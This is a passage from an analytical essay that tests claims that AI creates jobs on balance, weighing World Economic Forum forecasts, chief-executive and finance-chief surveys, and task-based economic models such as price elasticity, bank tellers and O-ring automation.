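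Others made the link less directly. The Japanese bank MUFG cited the Forum's totals under the title *Tech Innovations Tend to be Net Job Creators* (2025), although the text correctly listed all five causes. The title would fit a smaller number, since the trends that the Forum classes as technology add up to a net gain of about 10 million jobs, nearly all of it from digital access. Ni (2026), who heads the staffing company Adecco's business in China, used both totals in *AI is speeding workforce turnover*, an article on the Forum's own website, to show the scale of a transition that AI was accelerating.

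GZERO Media's *Automation is coming. Are you ready?* summarised the report briefly without this error. It credited the new jobs to broad trends "including the rise of AI", which is accurate but leaves out that AI's part was small.

### Earlier editions and the new one

The World Economic Forum published a new forecast, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), on 3 December 2026. It extends to 2032. The table compares it with the previous two editions, starting with *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023).

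| Edition | Employers | Period | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 803 | 2023–2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million (−2%) |
| 2025 | 1,043 | 2025–2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million (+7%) |
| 2027 | More than 1,500 | 2027–2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million (+6%) |

In the new edition, AI is the largest single cause of both job creation and job displacement, but its net effect is a gain of 0.4 million jobs, less than half a per cent of the total net gain of 89 million. Growing working-age populations contribute 11.2 million, and climate and energy trends 10.1 million. 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts AI's gross effect at about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced.

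Employers therefore now expect AI to create and displace more jobs, with a less favourable balance between the two. Between the two editions, the number of jobs they expected AI to displace doubled, while the number they expected it to create rose by about 70 per cent. This comparison is rough because the new survey covers more jobs and may define AI differently. But the expected net gain is now so small that AI's net effect would be negative if employers had overestimated the jobs it will create by just over 2 per cent. That margin is well within the error of a survey like this, so the Forum's figures are weak support for the claim that AI creates jobs on balance.

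Some news reports still misattributed the forecast's jobs to AI. IANS's *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), from an Indian news agency, credited AI with every job in the forecast. The German agency report dpa-AFX's *WEF* (2026) attributed the net gain of 89 million jobs to upheaval caused by AI, which is more than 200 times the Forum's own figure for AI's net effect. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) correctly reported that AI's net effect was close to zero.

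The 2023 edition gives another reason not to treat the totals as a measure of AI's effect on jobs. Half of the companies in that survey expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to eliminate them, yet the Forum forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs. The main causes of net losses were slower growth, supply shortages and the rising cost of living. If the net gain of 78 million forecast two years later showed that AI creates jobs, the 2023 figure would show that AI destroys them, even though twice as many companies expected it to create jobs as to eliminate them.

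The swing from a loss to a large gain also suggests the method may not be stable. The 2023 forecast covered 673 million jobs and the 2025 forecast 1.18 billion, so the two do not describe the same set of occupations. Large projections for single occupations also strongly affect the total. In 2023 the Forum expected about 3 million more jobs for agricultural professionals. The 2025 edition projected 35 million more farmworkers, and the figure for farmworkers in the newest edition is 12 million, according to 中财网. Without farmworkers, the net gain in the 2025 edition would have been 43 million.

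The 2018 and 2020 editions also forecast net gains. The 2018 edition forecast 133 million new jobs and 75 million displaced by 2022, and the 2020 edition forecast 97 million new jobs and 85 million displaced by 2025. Both forecasts concerned the shift of work between people and machines, so they are closer to the hopeful claim than the later totals are, but hard to compare with those totals.

These forecasts are difficult to check because no statistical office counts the jobs that a particular trend creates or displaces. Total employment isn't enough to check them either, since it also reflects recessions, pandemics and other events over the five years.

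The Forum did check its forecast for the automation of tasks. In 2020, employers expected machines to do 47 per cent of business tasks within five years. In 2023, they put the actual share at 34 per cent, only one point higher than three years before, and expected it to reach only 42 per cent by 2027. The Forum acknowledged that automation had been slower than employers expected. The 2025 edition divided tasks into those done by people, by machines and by both together, so it cannot be used to check whether the 47 per cent forecast came true on time.

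Employers overestimated the speed of automation, which should reassure people who worry about displacement. But the same employers supplied the forecasts of new jobs, and if they misjudged how quickly technology would change their own companies, they may also have misjudged how many people they would hire because of it.

### The 41 per cent who expected to cut staff

The 2025 survey also asked employers how they planned to respond to AI. Forty-one per cent expected to cut staff as AI became able to replicate people's roles, according to the World Economic Forum's chapter on workforce strategies. Critics of AI often quote this finding. It became widely known through headlines such as *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*, which the American broadcaster KSL put on a CNN story.

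The figure is a share of companies and not of jobs. A bank that plans to close a call centre with 2,000 staff and a manufacturer that plans to do without three bookkeepers both count once. Many of the same companies were also planning to invest in people:

- 77 per cent planned to retrain existing staff to work with AI.
- 69 per cent planned to recruit people who could design or improve AI tools.
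- 62 per cent planned to hire people with the skills to work alongside AI.
- 47 per cent planned to move employees out of roles that AI disrupts and into other positions.

These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of employers must have planned both to retrain staff and to cut their workforce. A company could do both by training 10 of its 50 clerks to work with AI and dismissing the other 40. Likewise, at least 10 per cent must have planned both to cut staff and to recruit people who could design or improve AI tools. The survey doesn't show whether the hiring or the cuts would involve more people.

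The chapter also reports that 41 per cent of employers expected to reduce staff because workers' skills would become obsolete. This figure covers all the trends together and is easy to confuse with the 41 per cent for AI.

CNN also reported that the Forum had dropped its 2023 statement that most technologies, including AI, would add jobs on balance. In its 2025 edition, the Forum still forecast net job gains from every technology on its list except robots, though most of the gains were tiny. Dropping the statement may suggest a change of mind, but the forecasts had not reversed.

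Executives sound more pessimistic when asked about AI's likely effects in general. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), published in January with a set of scenarios for 2030, reports a survey in which more than half of business executives expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24 per cent expected it to create new ones. Nearly 45 per cent expected higher profit margins, and far fewer expected higher wages. These figures are again shares of executives rather than jobs, so they are compatible with a net effect near zero if the minority who expect new jobs expect a lot of them.

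### What employers can know

It is reasonable to ask employers because they decide whom to hire, and a personnel director knows about a planned warehouse or a hiring freeze long before it appears in official statistics. Their answers about clerical work have also been consistent, with cashiers and administrative staff among the large losses in all three of the latest editions. That would be surprising if respondents were only guessing.

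The gross figures are useful even to someone who doubts the net one. If jobs equal to 22 per cent of today's total appear or disappear within five years, governments and schools need to plan for a lot of movement, whether the net result is a gain of 78 million jobs or a loss of 14 million. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023) likewise presented forecasting as a way to think about several possible futures rather than as a source of firm predictions. The conclusion of the 2025 edition calls the global outlook for employment strongly positive, but it also calls the overall picture mixed and says that uncertainty remains high.

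But employers know their plans better than they know the future, and their plans may conflict. Two parcel companies might each intend to hire 1,000 drivers because each expects to win the same contract. Adding their answers together would give a forecast of 2,000 new jobs when only 1,000 will be created. The survey also excluded small firms and could not include companies that don't exist yet. If AI helps small firms take business from large ones, or the reverse, a survey of large firms will miss the jobs gained or lost at small ones.

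Employers surveyed by the Forum also estimated that people did 47 per cent of tasks mainly on their own in 2025. They expected this share to fall to 33 per cent by 2030, with about four fifths of the fall due to automation. The Forum points out that the total amount of work could grow, and concludes that any concern about people running out of things to do would be misplaced. That conclusion is too strong, because the total would have to grow by about 42 per cent in five years for people to have as much to do on their own as before. If tasks that people share with machines count as well, growth of about 15 per cent would be enough. Growth of either size is possible, but the survey provides no evidence that it will happen.

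A net gain in jobs worldwide can also coincide with a shortage of work in many countries. The Forum's 2025 edition cites a World Bank estimate that 1.2 billion young people in emerging economies will reach working age over ten years, while those economies will add only 420 million jobs. Growing populations are one of the largest sources of new jobs in the forecast, but they also add people looking for work.

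The new jobs may not suit the people who lose the old ones. A bank clerk in Madrid gains nothing from a farm vacancy in another country, though both count towards the same global total. In its newest edition, the Forum studied for the first time how workers might move from shrinking occupations to growing ones. It found that 44 per cent of the roles most similar to a declining role were also declining, and that about six in ten routes into a growing role led to a different family of jobs. Employers expected 64 of every 100 workers to need training by 2032, and thought 14 of them were unlikely to get it, up from 11 in the previous edition.

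## What chief executives say about headcount

The World Economic Forum asked employers about everything that might change their workforce. Other surveys of executives covered only AI, and the premise that chief executives plan to hire is based on surveys of this kind. The survey that best fits this premise comes from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Martin may have had another in mind, but few could give him stronger support.

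KPMG (2026) surveyed 100 chief executives of American companies with annual revenue above $500 million, more than a third of which took in over $10 billion. Fifty-five per cent of the chief executives expected to increase hiring over the next year as a direct result of AI, 36 per cent expected no net change in their workforce, and 9 per cent expected cuts that they attributed to AI.

### What KPMG asked

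KPMG's *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A Amidst Subdued Confidence* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives the wording of many of the questions, but not the one about hiring. The wording matters because hiring differs from headcount, the number of people a firm employs. A company that hired 200 people last year and 300 this year has increased its hiring, but if 400 people leave this year, its headcount still falls by 100.

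It is also unclear whether the 9 per cent expected fewer staff overall or only cuts in some departments. The three shares add up to 100, which suggests that the chief executives chose between more staff, the same and fewer. But KPMG describes the 9 per cent as part of the more than one in five who expected reductions "in targeted areas". A chief executive who plans to close a claims department and open a bigger data department could belong to that group and still expect the company's headcount to grow. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) uses the simpler reading and reports that 9 per cent plan to reduce their workforce because of AI.

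KPMG had only 100 respondents, and even if it had picked them at random, the 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That margin is too small to erase the optimists' lead.

Other answers suggest that much of the expected hiring is for technical specialists. Sixty-one per cent of the chief executives worried about finding the technical AI staff they needed. Forty-six per cent said their main way of closing the gap was to train existing employees, and 34 per cent said it was to hire. Two thirds had not yet redefined roles or career paths for AI, so many were predicting headcount before they had settled which roles they would need. Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the United States, described a similar pattern at his firm in an interview for Lichtenberg's *CEOs are using one number in the AI age* (2026). He said KPMG's headcount was not down, but it was hiring technologists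 and "orchestrators" who manage large parts of its workflow. He called jobs made up of repetitive tasks "a scary place to be right now".

KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells audit, tax and advisory services to large companies, and it benefits when clients see AI as a necessary investment that they can make without cutting staff. This does not make the figures wrong, but one seems inconsistent with Walsh's own account. In the survey, 84 per cent said that returns on generative AI had met or exceeded their expectations, while Walsh told Axios that most companies were not realising a return and could not yet see one. Perhaps the chief executives had expected little, or perhaps they gave a more favourable account in the survey than KPMG's consultants hear at work.

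A larger KPMG survey from the summer of 2025, also reported by Axios, had much less hopeful results, with 35 per cent of chief executives worldwide planning reductions in some areas because of AI over the next two to five years. The longer period may explain much of the difference, since a company can hire in 2026 to install systems that let it employ fewer people in 2029.

### Why a share of firms is not a number of jobs

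Suppose 100 firms have 1,000 staff each, and their plans match KPMG's percentages. Fifty-five firms grow by 1 per cent, which adds 550 jobs. Nine shrink by 10 per cent, which removes 900, and the other 36 stay the same size. About six times as many firms grow as shrink, yet total employment falls by 350. If the 55 firms grow by 2 per cent instead, they add 1,100 jobs and total employment rises by 200. Total employment stays the same if they grow by about 1.6 per cent.

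KPMG does not report how many people the 55 per cent would hire or the 9 per cent would let go, so its results are compatible with either a net gain or a net loss of jobs. The contrast between a 10 per cent cut and 1 per cent growth is hypothetical but plausible, because a firm can close a department in a month but usually adds specialists a few at a time.

Total employment can also fall while most employers grow, because employers differ in size. If 90 workshops with 100 staff each hire one person, and a bank cuts 1 per cent of its 20,000 staff, then 90 of the 91 employers have grown but there are 110 fewer jobs overall.

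The same applies to alarming percentages, such as the Forum's 41 per cent. If 44 of the 100 firms each cut two of its 1,000 staff, total employment would fall by less than 0.1 per cent.

### The finance chiefs' estimate

Two teams of economists asked executives how much AI would change employment at their firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers. Most of the executives belong to a panel that Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey every quarter. The panel answered between 11 November and 16 December 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace?* (2026).

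The study's best-known figure, 44 per cent, is the share of finance chiefs who named something when asked an open question about which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half wrote that it would replace none, and 6 per cent were unsure. Angelo's Fortune article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026) reported that the 44 per cent planned AI-related job cuts, but their answers don't establish that. A finance chief who writes "data entry" may intend to dismiss the clerks, leave the next vacancy unfilled, or give the same clerks other work.

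Asked separately what percentage change in total employment AI would cause in 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected an average fall of 0.7 per cent, while smaller firms expected a rise of 0.08 per cent. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the American economy and estimated 501,836 fewer jobs, a little under 0.4 per cent of the workforce, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs lost. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that finance chiefs as a group are mistaken.

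Finance and high-skill services account for about three quarters of the expected loss. The estimates for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, are also negative but too imprecise to rule out no change or a small gain.

The gap between large and small firms weakens the hopeful reading of KPMG's survey, because KPMG surveyed only companies with large revenues, and finance chiefs expected job losses at large firms. The two results may still be compatible, since chief executives may have been thinking of the specialists they wanted to recruit, and finance chiefs of the whole payroll. Finance chiefs expected routine clerical workers' share of staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, with technical workers making up part of the difference. A company going through that change would be hiring some workers because of AI in the same year that AI reduced its total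 headcount.

However, the finance chiefs ranked lower costs, including labour costs, among their least important motives for investing in AI, according to CFO Dive. John Graham of Duke University, who helped lead the study, told Angelo that the result was "not the doomsday job scenario", and added that nobody knew what would happen in 2028.

Angelo's headline figure of a ninefold rise in AI layoffs comes from dividing an expected loss of 502,000 jobs by the about 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. These are different measures, since the 2025 count covers announced dismissals and the estimate is a net change in headcount, which also falls when firms leave posts empty.

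### The survey of 6,000 executives

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put similar questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives came from panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. More than 90 per cent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent, which the researchers estimate as about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

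The executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers gave each range a single value in order to calculate an average. The published shares roughly reproduce the result:

| Expected effect of AI on the firm's employment | Share of firms | Value given to each answer | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 5% | 8% | −7.5% | −0.60 points |
| Smaller fall | 18% | −2.5% | −0.45 points |
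| No effect | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Rise of any size | About 11% | +2.5% or +7.5% | At least +0.28 points |

More than half of the expected losses come from the 8 per cent of firms that foresaw a large fall. The researchers chose to treat a large fall as a 7.5 per cent cut in headcount. If these firms instead cut 15 per cent on average, the overall fall would be almost twice as large.

American executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent over the three years, or about 0.4 per cent a year, which is close to what the finance chiefs expected for 2026. The agreement is encouraging, but the surveys are not fully independent because the Atlanta Fed helped to run both. British executives expected a fall of 1.4 per cent, with the largest losses in shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants rather than in finance. Australian firms were evenly split between expecting gains and expecting losses.

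The same executives expected AI to raise productivity, measured as sales per employee, by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent. They expected more business, but not enough to need all their current staff. In this forecast demand grows more slowly than productivity, and Amodei's argument depends on that not happening.

When Yotzov and colleagues asked American employees the same question, they expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5 per cent over three years. Workers can therefore be more hopeful than executives about headcount at their firms.

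### Two figures that changed in the retelling

*C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, an article in the business publication Chief Executive, reports that 31 per cent of companies had already reduced headcount because of AI. But the article gives that figure in a list of reasons for cutting frontline staff in 2025, behind changes in revenue (59 per cent) and cost-cutting (52 per cent). That year, 21.3 per cent of companies cut frontline staff. If the 31 per cent refers to those companies, as the list implies, about 7 per cent of all companies cut frontline staff partly because of AI.

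In the same survey, 35.2 per cent of companies increased their frontline staff in 2025. A separate poll by the publication in January 2026 found that 53 per cent planned to increase total headcount that year and 18 per cent planned to reduce it. The 53 per cent is close to KPMG's 55 per cent, but it covers hiring for any reason. Some of KPMG's respondents may also have been thinking of general growth plans when they credited AI with their hiring.

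The trend in surveys by EY, another large accounting and consulting firm, favours the hopeful side. The share of chief executives who expected AI investment to reduce headcount fell from 46 per cent in January 2025 to 24 per cent in December (EY, 2026). In December, 69 per cent expected it to lead them to keep their current staffing or hire. EY counted those two answers together, so the 69 per cent could be mostly chief executives who expected no change.

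Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* extended the decline to 20 per cent, using EY's spring 2026 survey of 1,200 chief executives, which asked a different question. In EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), chief executives chose up to two ways in which AI would change their workforce strategy over the next three years, from a list that included "reducing hiring in certain roles", redesigning roles, retraining staff and recruiting AI specialists. Someone who expected to do all four could report only two. The fall from 46 to 24 per cent may reflect a real change of mind, but the further fall to 20 may come from the new question.

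British executives, by contrast, came to expect larger cuts during 2025. Early in the year, they told the Bank of England's panel that AI would lower employment at their firms by 0.8 per cent over three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that the expected reduction had grown to 1.4 per cent by the winter. EY's trend and the British one can both be right if fewer firms expected cuts but those that did expected deeper ones. EY's percentages would show only the fall in the share of firms expecting cuts.

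### From hiring plans to additional jobs

Even a perfect survey of planned hiring would not be enough to show that AI creates jobs. Plans can change, and many of these depend on technology that firms have barely begun to use. A December 2025 survey published by Harvard Business Review, and summarised in Project Liberty's *The AI jobs crisis* (2026), found that many managers were basing workforce decisions on what AI might do in future. A firm may have to rehire staff it dismissed too early, or disband a large AI team if the returns don't come.

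Some firms will also grow at the expense of others. Walsh told Lichtenberg that he expected labour to become a smaller part of the cost of each KPMG engagement, which would let the firm handle far more work. He also warned that companies risk losing market share if they fail to keep up. Suppose one accounting firm uses AI to lower its fees and wins clients from a rival. It hires 50 people to serve them, and the rival lays off the 80 who used to. The winner's chief executive would tell KPMG that AI had increased hiring. The loser's would probably blame falling revenue, the most common reason companies gave in Chief Executive's survey for cutting frontline staff. AI would have eliminated 30 jobs on balance, but KPMG's survey would show one firm hiring because of AI and none cutting because of it.

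Reduced hiring is even easier to miss. If 100 people leave a firm of 1,000 each year, management can shrink the workforce by 30 by hiring only 70 replacements, and the chief executive can truthfully say there were no layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to lower employment how they would reduce it. The firms expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. By November 2026, Anthropic's interviews at firms using Claude also pointed to reduced hiring.

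Chief executives of large companies described similar restraint to the Oliver Wyman Forum, the research arm of the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Its report, *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026), found that 45 per cent were holding headcount flat, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and that the share reducing junior roles had doubled. A company that holds headcount flat when it would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent has about 3 per cent fewer jobs than it would have had, though it has not cut any and AI may not be the reason. An executive comparing this year with last would report no change, so KPMG's 36 per cent could include companies like this.

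Executives also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's part in their decisions. A company that wants higher profits, or hired too many people in a boom, may blame layoffs on AI because that sounds better than the real reason. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) thought many AI-related layoffs could be a diversion of this kind. A company that really is replacing staff with AI may prefer to speak of restructuring so as not to frighten its employees and customers. No survey shows which motive is stronger. Both probably matter less in the central banks' panels, whose members answer routine questions every month or quarter, than in public announcements.

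### What executives are in a position to know

A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that executives' expectations deserve more weight than those of economists or technologists because executives decide whom to hire. Yotzov and colleagues make much the same case for their own survey. They argue that knowledge about how AI will affect each firm is scattered across the economy, and that senior executives have the best view of their own part of it. The record supports them, since the American and British panels' year-ahead forecasts of employment at their firms closely matched what happened.

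That is a good reason to take executives seriously, but it supports the hopeful argument less than it seems to. The forecasts that proved accurate were estimates of how much employment would change. When executives estimate AI's effect in the same way, the average is a loss of 0.7 per cent. Someone who trusts them on hiring should prefer that estimate to KPMG's count of firms. Their record of accuracy also concerns total employment over one year. A forecast of AI's share of the change over three years is harder to test, for the same reason as the Forum's forecasts.

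Executives know much less about what happens outside their firms. Yotzov and colleagues did not survey companies that have yet to open, and did not ask executives to predict the jobs that might follow if AI lowers prices or raises incomes and people spend the extra money elsewhere. New jobs from these sources could outweigh a 0.7 per cent loss at existing firms. The case for net job creation depends on them, but executives' hiring plans contain no evidence of how many there will be.

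## Whether AI that replaces tasks leaves jobs in place

Economists' standard model of the jobs that may appear when AI makes goods and services cheaper treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that machines take over tasks. The hopeful argument's fourth premise starts from the same idea, but the model does not support that premise as a general rule. Automating part of a job can raise or lower the number of people who do it, depending mainly on how much more customers buy and whether the remaining tasks still need a person.

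### A job as a bundle of tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described occupations by the tasks people do in them. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help people with tasks that need problem-solving or complex communication. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built on this idea with a model of the whole economy in which firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine.

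Automation affects employment in three ways. Take an insurer whose clerks spend 40 per cent of their time typing claim forms into a database. Software that reads the forms removes this work, so the insurer needs fewer clerks for the same number of claims. Economists call this the displacement effect, although the clerks lose tasks and not necessarily their jobs. The second is the productivity effect. Each claim costs less to handle, so the insurer can lower its premiums and sell more policies, and its customers have more money to spend on other things. Finally, the software creates new tasks, because somebody has to correct the forms it misreads and talk to customers who dispute the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

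The balance among the three effects can change. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) summarise Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. According to these estimates, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were created at only about half the rate from 1987 to 2017.

### When cheaper work means more workers

The productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service to 0.6 of its former level, and the price falls in step. If e is the elasticity, customers buy 0.6^(−e) times as much as before. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it changes by this factor:

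0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e)

| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold for every 100 before | Workers for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 129 |

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. Above it, the occupation grows even though each unit takes less work.

The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost, that AI costs nothing and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. It also assumes that wages, quality and the elasticity stay the same. Most realistic changes to these assumptions make the result worse for workers. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the same saving lowers the price to 0.8 of its old level, and at an elasticity of 1.5 employment falls from 100 workers to 84 instead of rising to 129. Keeping all 100 would take an elasticity of about 2.3. If the firm leaves its price unchanged and keeps the saving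 as profit, 60 workers remain.

The formula describes one occupation, not the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about 77 pounds on the service for every 100 they used to spend. They can spend the other 23 elsewhere, which supports other jobs. Net job creation depends on those jobs too, and they are much harder to trace to AI.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The economist James Bessen went through scattered records and found that the number of American bank tellers held steady or rose slightly as cash machines spread (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers*, 2015). Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, *Creative destruction from ATMs*, 2015). By contrast, Barack Obama, as president, gave the cash machine as an example of businesses learning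 to manage with far fewer workers.

Bessen's explanation was that the machines made a branch cheaper to run. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time dealing with customers. This is a modest example of the productivity effect, since the number of tellers grew by about 5 per cent over 17 years, while total American employment grew by about a quarter.

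Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and that job postings have dropped by almost two thirds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further fall of 13 per cent, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. It also expects about 26,800 teller openings a year because people retire or move on, so many vacancies do not mean that an occupation is growing.

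Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the later decline in teller jobs to the smartphone. This fits the dates better than Lichtenberg's account, which treats the decline as a delayed effect of the cash machine. Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, but customers still had reasons to visit. Banking apps removed the need for many of those visits, and so for the tellers' other tasks. AI could have either effect. A tool that drafts letters for a solicitor resembles the cash machine, while an AI service that lets people settle a dispute without a solicitor resembles the app.

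### Whether pessimists assume a fixed amount of work

Economists have a name for the belief that there is only so much work to do, so that every task a machine takes leaves less for people. They call it the lump-of-labour fallacy, and a16z, the venture capital firm where David George is a partner, accuses pessimists about AI of committing it. Its examples come from three trades:

- Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 per cent in 2017, while farm output almost tripled and workers moved into factories, shops and offices.
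- Spreadsheets came with a loss of about 1 million bookkeepers and a gain of about 1.5 million financial analysts.
- Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but those who remain have seen their pay rise from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average.

These cases are good evidence that human wants aren't fixed. They don't answer the more serious pessimistic argument, which is that people may not be the ones who do the new work, however much of it there is. Farm workers displaced by tractors moved into factory and office jobs that tractors couldn't do. If AI can also do much of the new work, the economy can grow without employing more people.

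a16z points out that, after allowing for ageing, about the same share of Americans has work now as in 2000. This suggests that the economy absorbed the travel agents displaced by online booking, but not that online booking added jobs overall.

In a footnote, a16z accepts that demand for some things has limits, since few households want a third car, but it considers it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has reached its limit. That may be right, but people buy particular services rather than thinking in general, and a small company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accountants become. A more concrete reason for optimism, given in another footnote, is that building data centres has sharply raised demand for skilled tradespeople, which a16z expects to last at least until the end of the decade.

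Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an online school for AI skills, argues in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* that AI creates vastly more jobs than it destroys. He writes that coding tools have affected software engineering more than any other field, yet companies are still hiring plenty of software engineers and American unemployment is a healthy 4.3 per cent.

Hiring of programmers is strong, as the elasticity formula predicts if companies want much more software when it gets cheaper. This supports the hopeful view in the field where pessimists might have expected trouble first. But it is weak evidence about occupations whose customers will not buy much more, and the national unemployment rate cannot show AI's part in it, so neither fact supports "vastly."

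Ng also thinks that gloomy forecasts help AI companies charge more. Business software usually costs $100 to $1,000 per user per year, but a product that replaces an employee earning $100,000 can plausibly sell for $10,000.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has predicted that AI will fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* supposes the forecast is right and asks whether the jobs would then disappear. In his March 2026 lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, Autor, who helped create the task model, asks whether economists need a richer notion of a job than a list of tasks that machines take or create.

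One such idea is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer argued that in some work, one weak step spoils the whole. Imas applies this to AI in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, drawing on a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The model multiplies the quality levels of a worker's tasks instead of adding them.

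Suppose a consultant has eight hours and four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over two tasks at a quality of 2, the consultant can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even if AI did its two tasks only half as well as the consultant had, at a quality of 1, output would still be 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.

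The general rule is that automating k of n tasks raises output if

θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k) > (ah/n)^n

where θ is the quality of AI's work, h is the worker's hours and a is the quality the worker achieves per hour. Imas calls the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the focus effect. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that measures which add up exposed tasks one by one overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Anthropic's observed exposure is a measure of this kind.

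The focus effect is the best theoretical support for the premise that AI replaces tasks rather than people, because it explains how automation can make the remaining worker more valuable. The effect depends on the extra hours being useful. If a consultant does as well with two hours on a client meeting as with four, the consultant gains nothing from the additional time.

Making workers more valuable also does not guarantee that employers will hire more of them. Imas says productivity gains can still lead to large layoffs if customers do not buy much more at the lower price. The title of his May 2026 interview on the podcast Plain English with Derek Thompson, *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, is more confident than his essay supports.

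Imas also warns about jobs with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of a job's 20 tasks, it must still pay someone to do the other 19, but if that task is the only one left, the firm saves the entire salary. He therefore worries more about America's roughly 3 million truck drivers, whose main task is driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. Consultants would nonetheless rank above truck drivers on scores of exposure to AI models.

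A reader commenting on the essay concludes from this that a job with many tasks may look safer and safer as AI takes them over, until only one is left and the firm has a strong reason to automate it. Gans and Goldfarb's results are consistent with this, because in their model firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. A job's stability so far may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will survive the next improvement.

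### The last 10 per cent of a job

Amodei's claim that the last 10 per cent of a job expands to fill the working day is a version of the focus effect, and he credited the idea partly to Imas. If each worker becomes ten times as productive and the price falls in proportion, the same formula as before multiplies employment by 0.1^(1−e), where e is the elasticity of demand. A hundred workers become 316 at an elasticity of 1.5, but only 32 at an elasticity of 0.5. A larger productivity gain makes the rise or fall in employment larger, so it does not by itself imply more jobs.

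In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans examines when Amodei's picture holds. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may give clients better advice, and better advice can attract new clients, just as lower fees can. But the result might also be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks disappear. Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson on the expertise a job requires. If software removes routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's day, the difficult cases remain. The clerks who can handle them may earn more, but fewer people qualify. If AI instead removes the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. Higher pay in an occupation is therefore not evidence that it has more jobs.

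The tasks that remain after automation may also belong to someone else's job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. In a law firm, AI that takes over document review would replace only some of the work of a partner, who still advises clients and answers for results, but it would replace a paralegal who did nothing else.

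Amodei did not treat the argument as settled. Two weeks after the remark, he warned in a Fox News interview of a "serious employment crisis" among entry-level office workers, according to Editorji's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026).

### Whether people will do the new tasks

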